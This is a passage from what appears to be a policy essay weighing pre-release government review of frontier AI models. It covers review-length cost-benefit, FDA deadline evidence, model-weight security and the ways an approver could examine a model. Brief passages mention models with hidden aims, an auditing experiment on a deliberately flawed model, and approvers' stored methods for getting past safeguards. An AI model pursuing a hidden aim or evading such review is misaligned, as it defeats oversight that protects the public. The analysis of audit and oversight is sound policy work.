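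Models with published weights may not have to wait, since the White House reportedly exempted them from its framework. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index to estimate an average lag of four months since January.

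If only closed models had to be reviewed, a 30-day review would use up a third of their lead by Raschka's measure, and a 90-day review would use up nearly all of it. Customers could then download a Chinese model about as good as the best American one they were allowed to use.

Each day of review might shorten the lead by less than a day, because some open models may depend on closed ones. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British think tank RUSI, recall OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have sent OpenAI's models huge numbers of automated queries and trained on the answers. Rivals can't copy a model this way until they can query it. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their technical lead is probably longer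 than 93 days.

### When a review is worth the wait

A review pays when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefits people lose during the delay. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a serious defect its developer missed, *c* the chance that the approver catches it, *H* the harm it would do, *B* the benefit lost each day and *d* the length of the review in days. The review is worth having if:

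*p* × *c* × *H* > *d* × *B*

*B* is only the new model's advantage over the old one, because the old one stays on sale during the review.

In an example with invented numbers, the probability of a missed defect is 2 percent, the harm would be $100 billion, and the new model is worth $10 million a day more than the old one. The approver catches a quarter of the defects the developer missed, which is about what to expect when the two have fairly similar blind spots. The review prevents 0.02 × 0.25 × $100 billion, or $500 million, of expected harm. Thirty days of waiting cost $300 million, so the review is worth the delay.

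If a 90-day review caught 40 percent of the missed defects, it would prevent $800 million of expected harm and cost $900 million. The extra 60 days would prevent another $300 million of harm and cost $600 million. An approver should keep testing only while the next day of tests is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes, so it should run the most revealing tests first.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the approver's success rate the same however long the review lasts.

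| Assumption changed | Expected harm prevented | Longest review that pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 50 days |
| The new model is worth $30 million a day | $500 million | 17 days |
| The approver catches 70 percent of missed defects | $1.4 billion | 140 days |
| The probability of a missed defect is 0.1 percent | $25 million | 2.5 days |
| The harm would be $1 billion | $5 million | Half a day |
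| The harm would be $500 billion | $2.5 billion | 250 days |

The result depends mainly on the size of the harm. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe begins at roughly $1 billion in losses, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with hundreds of billions. Moving from the lower figure to the higher increases the time a review could justify from barely a morning to eight months. A better approver has a much smaller effect, because going from catching 25 percent of defects to catching all of them is only a fourfold improvement.

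Nobody can measure *H* or *p* with any confidence, so the calculation won't settle an argument about a particular model, but it does help to locate the disagreement. For example, two people who agree on how useful a new model is and how good the approver is can still reasonably disagree about a 30-day review because they have different views of the worst thing the model could do.

Most releases would not justify a month's delay. For example, a cheaper version of a model that the approver has already examined is unlikely to have a new defect that would cost $100 billion. A long review makes sense for the few models that may have a dangerous new ability.

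*H* may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose an approver blocks a closed model because criminals could misuse it, and somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model 93 days later. Blocking the first model prevents only the misuse that would have happened in those 93 days, plus any later harm that defenders avoid by using the time well. This reasoning does not apply when the danger is a hidden aim in one particular model, because a rival's release would not bring that danger back.

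### What happened when drug review got faster

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to decide most applications by a target date, at first 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. Congress shortened the target for ordinary drugs to 10 months in 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

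Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimated that faster review raised social surplus, the combined gain to patients and drug companies, by $18 billion to $31 billion. They put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The net gain is $1.4 billion using the least favourable pair of figures and about $25 billion using the most favourable.

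Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, worked out a method for evaluating the FDA. They point out that the agency demands evidence for every drug, but there was no agreed way to evaluate the agency's own record. An AI approver would start with the same problem and should publish its review times and mistakes from the beginning so that others can evaluate it.

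The estimates are good evidence that slow approval can cause large losses, but weaker evidence that deadlines help. The 1992 law gave the FDA money as well as target dates, and some of the gain probably came from the extra reviewers this money funded. Drugs are also an imperfect comparison for AI. A patient waiting for the first effective drug for a disease has no alternative, while someone waiting for a new AI model can use an older one. But a model that can break into computers can harm people who never use it, whereas a bad drug harms only the people who take it.

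### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied the deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, using approval times for every new type of drug the FDA had reviewed from 1950 to 2004. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that after the 1992 law, approvals bunched up in the last two months before the deadline, which had not happened in the previous four decades. A drug was 2.7 times as likely to be approved in those two months as in the two months after.

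Drugs from that last-minute group were three times as likely as other drugs to leave the market for safety reasons, and two to seven times as likely to need a "black box" warning, the most severe kind. They included the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as CTV News noted.

The FDA objected to Carpenter's finding that drugs approved near a deadline were more likely to have severe safety problems later. "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," said Janet Woodcock, its head of drugs, who added that the agency could always refuse a doubtful one. The agency also found mistakes in his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records had missed some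 too. He published his raw data and new figures, which showed that 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

The corrected gap is still large, at threefold, down from nearly fivefold, but it rests on roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Another possible explanation is that doubtful drugs take longer to review and so are approved closer to the deadline. The researchers found no sign that drugs approved near the deadline were riskier to begin with. For example, they were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to have gone before an outside advisory panel. This makes deadline pressure the more likely explanation, though a study of past approvals can't exclude a difference that nobody recorded.

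Carpenter thinks the pressure came from the FDA's fear for its reputation, because investors, analysts and patient groups complain when it misses a deadline. He and Justin Grimmer built a mathematical model in which errors grow faster than the penalty for lateness, so doubling the penalty could increase errors fourfold or more. An AI approver with 30 days, few staff and a trillion-dollar company asking for updates would feel this pressure strongly.

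Carpenter recommends paying for more reviewers and relying less on deadlines, and the savings could justify the expense. If a day's delay costs $10 million, as in the invented example, finishing one review two days sooner saves $20 million, which is more than CAISI's annual budget of $15 million. Developers could cover the expense through fees, as drug companies did for about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. Developers should owe the fee when they apply, whatever the decision, so that the approver earns nothing extra by approving a system.

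### An unpredictable approver is slow too

Besides delay, the Cato Institute expects that drug-style approval of AI would let developers capture the agency, that politicians would use the agency to punish companies they dislike, and that nobody would be sure of the law. It considers retaliation especially likely because AI can produce expressive content, which gives officials a reason to care about the opinions a model expresses. RANE, a risk analysis company, warned in June 2026 that the administration's limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win the competition to sell models abroad.

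These are serious objections to any approver, but they don't show that releases in the United States are faster without a formal one. Under the informal arrangement, officials kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days and GPT-5.6 in a limited preview for 12, and OpenAI could not tell customers in advance how long the process would take. Cato itself calls this arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" and wants Congress to write a statute. It says a formal process would require officials to decide on technical grounds, publish their reasons and allow appeals.

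Losing a model for 18 days after companies have built it into their products does more harm than waiting 18 days for a new one. A developer can plan around a 30-day review it knows about in advance. It can also submit its safety case and security arrangements while the model is still in training, so less remains to be done at the end.

Cato's concern about political punishment is harder to answer. A statute that requires officials to publish their reasons makes retaliation harder to hide, but officials who want to retaliate can still find a technical excuse.

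### More people near the weights

Outside approval stops a bribed employee or a hurried executive from releasing a model alone, but the approver has to examine the model, which exposes it to more people and computers. Anyone who steals a model's weights gains what RAND, a US research organisation, calls "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", because the developer's filters and monitors don't apply to a copy on someone else's computer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on the subject, lists 38 distinct attack methods. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to states.

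One of the first steps RAND recommends is to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. An outside review increases that number. Suppose 50 employees have access and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or 4.9 percent. Adding 20 reviewers with the same access raises it to 6.8 percent. Requiring two people to approve any copying would reduce both figures greatly, but only if the reviewers' organisation follows the rule as strictly as the developer does.

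### Three ways to examine a model

Approvers can receive a copy of the model's weights, but they don't always need one. They can also test the model through an interface over the internet or work on the developer's premises.

| Method | What the approver can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the weights | Almost anything about the model itself, but little about the developer's filters, monitoring or staff | The whole model, permanently |
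| Test through an interface | How the model answers requests, and sometimes the probabilities behind its answers or its response to further training | Login details, ways around the safeguards, and answers that could help a rival train a copy |
| Work on site | Potentially the weights, training data, safeguards and records, with staff to explain them | Research methods and anything else a visitor can remember |

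Sending the weights out is the most dangerous choice. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. An approver that held weights from five developers would also become the best single place to steal frontier models.

Giving reviewers access only through an interface exposes much less of the system, but they also learn much less about it. Hurel and colleagues explain that reviewers who see only answers can try a limited number of requests and may mistake the cause of what they observe. Such access could be enough to find out whether a determined user can get instructions for making a weapon, but it is a poor way to look for hidden aims. In Anthropic's experiment with a deliberately flawed model, the only team that failed was the one restricted to sending requests.

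Ordinary interface problems also matter a great deal to an approver. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists updates that invalidate earlier results, very low request limits, and providers who switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy. An evaluator can mention such a problem in its report, but an approver could test one model and approve another, so the interface would have to provide proof of which version answered each request.

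On-site review gives the approver the most access possible without the weights leaving the building. OpenAI's embedded assessors already work roughly this way. But the developer runs the building and employs the people who answer the approver's questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that setting up the technical, legal and physical safeguards occupies the developer's staff, who may also be needed for its internal safety tests.

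On-site work is also awkward for a government with secret tests. The NSA's benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified, so the agency is unlikely to want to run it on a company's computers, and the company won't want to send its weights to the agency. They need a machine on which neither can read the other's secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that secure facilities of this kind can allow deeper scrutiny with limited harm to security, but that developers and auditors have yet to build much of what is already possible.

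With current tools, the best arrangement is probably to have skilled attackers test the safeguards through an interface and a few vetted people study the model's internal workings on site, without giving anyone a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues similarly recommend adjusting protections to each kind of test. They base their advice on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and concede that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how outsiders gain access, supported the project.

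### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Keeping the weights in the building doesn't protect the methods used to train them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A frontier model's weights fill an enormous file, so a security team can watch for attempts to copy it, but a reviewer could memorize a valuable training method and leave with it undetected.

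The report identifies 44 ways to obtain these ideas. Many don't involve computers, and the experts RAND consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless or disloyal people. *Expanding External Access* warns that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass on what they know.

Some of the usual advice on independence conflicts with security. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to cap a verifier's income from any one developer, which would make the verifier work for several competitors. Rotating the verifier's examiners would spread each company's secrets among more people.

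RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information they need. An approver can't fully compartmentalise, because somebody has to judge the model as a whole. It could have a small permanent team that sees everything, and specialists who see only what their own tests require. At RAND's two highest security levels, staff would work in isolated, shielded rooms and accept government-style vetting and limits on travel. An approver holding the same secrets would need the same protection, since a thief will choose whichever organisation is easier to rob. A small private verifier could seldom afford this, which is another reason for it to work inside the developer's building.

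### The approver as a target

Even if an approver held no model weights, it would hold valuable unpublished findings, such as working methods of getting past several companies' safeguards. A spy could learn about all of those companies by breaking into the approver, instead of having to break into each one.

Stolen credentials are a likely way for attackers to get in. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The companies had already given the chatbot access, so the attackers did not have to defeat Salesforce's own defences. Access can also remain open after it is no longer needed. Hurel and colleagues cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in training a model, though nobody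 is known to have misused it. An approver's credentials should expire when each review ends, and its unpublished findings should be destroyed or moved offline once the developer has fixed the problems.

Some attackers would want to influence the decision itself. A developer's allies might bribe or threaten an official to approve a model, and a rival or a hostile government might do the same to hold one back. An attack that closed the approver's offices for two weeks would stop every company's releases if approval were required, but would let every model through if the approver had only a veto with a deadline. A standby office with its own staff and keys would help in both cases.

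Advance knowledge of the decision is also worth money. According to IT之家, private investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. If news of a refusal lowered the value of such a company by 2 percent, investors would lose about $20 billion, and anyone who knew beforehand could profit from the fall. In 2011, an FDA chemist, Cheng Yi Liang, pleaded guilty to trading on the agency's unpublished drug decisions. An AI approver would have to ban its staff from owning shares in the industry and announce its decisions to everyone at the same time.

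If the approver never holds the weights, leaked research methods mainly hurt the developer, but leaked working attacks can also hurt the public. The approver should therefore spend its security budget first on protecting the list of weaknesses it has found.

### Defenders who have to wait

When a review delays the release of a good model, security teams have to work without it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the result as one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so a review that holds back a better closed model for a month leaves them with that capability while denying defenders a stronger model.

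The better model would also have helped attackers if its developer had released it to everyone. A limited preview for defenders is the obvious compromise, and Anthropic used one for Mythos. The June executive order puts the government's review before any such preview, so the companies that maintain browsers and power grids must wait until the review ends. Letting a few of them use the model from the first day of the review would considerably reduce the harm caused by the delay. Each company with access is another place from which the model could leak, so these companies should use it through an interface and keep no copy.

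### Who pays for the delay

The same review costs a small developer a far larger share of its revenue. A review that costs $5 million in fees and staff time would take 10 percent of a year's revenue from a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.01 percent from one with sales of $50 billion. During a 90-day review, a large developer can keep selling its previous model, while a start-up with only one model has nothing to sell. If the start-up spends $20 million a month, it will use up $60 million before it earns anything. The FRONTIER Act protects smaller companies by exempting them from its heavier duties, but those duties would then not apply to a small company that builds a dangerous model. Charging fees in proportion to revenue and reviewing start-ups first would be a fairer way to help them.

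Many publishers of open weights give their models away. In the same September week as the big companies' launches, for example, a university in Abu Dhabi released a family of open models called K2 Horizon. An organisation like that may have no sales from which to pay for a review. Its models arguably need one more than hosted models of equal ability, because nobody can recall them after release. A government that wants the review might therefore have to pay for it.

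A review that covered only American open models would achieve little. Amazon's Ergo, the best of them, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026, according to Raschka. A 90-day review would have extended that lag to 265 days, while anyone in the United States could have downloaded a Chinese model only about three months behind. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a model's weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. An approval rule has the same limitation.

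Users abroad bear losses that an approver may never consider. Hospitals and banks in other countries had no say in the June directive against Anthropic's models. An American agency answers to American voters, so it will tend to overlook how a release would benefit people elsewhere. It may also overlook the harm a model could do to them.

Other countries could respond by setting up their own approvers. If five reviewed a model one after another, taking 30 days each, it would wait 150 days, longer than the lead of closed models over open ones. Simultaneous reviews would take 30 days. But if each country had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. The European Union avoids this with vaccines by requiring every member to accept a batch that one member's laboratory has passed. To do the same for AI, countries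 would first have to agree on the tests, because otherwise developers would take their models to the most lenient approver.
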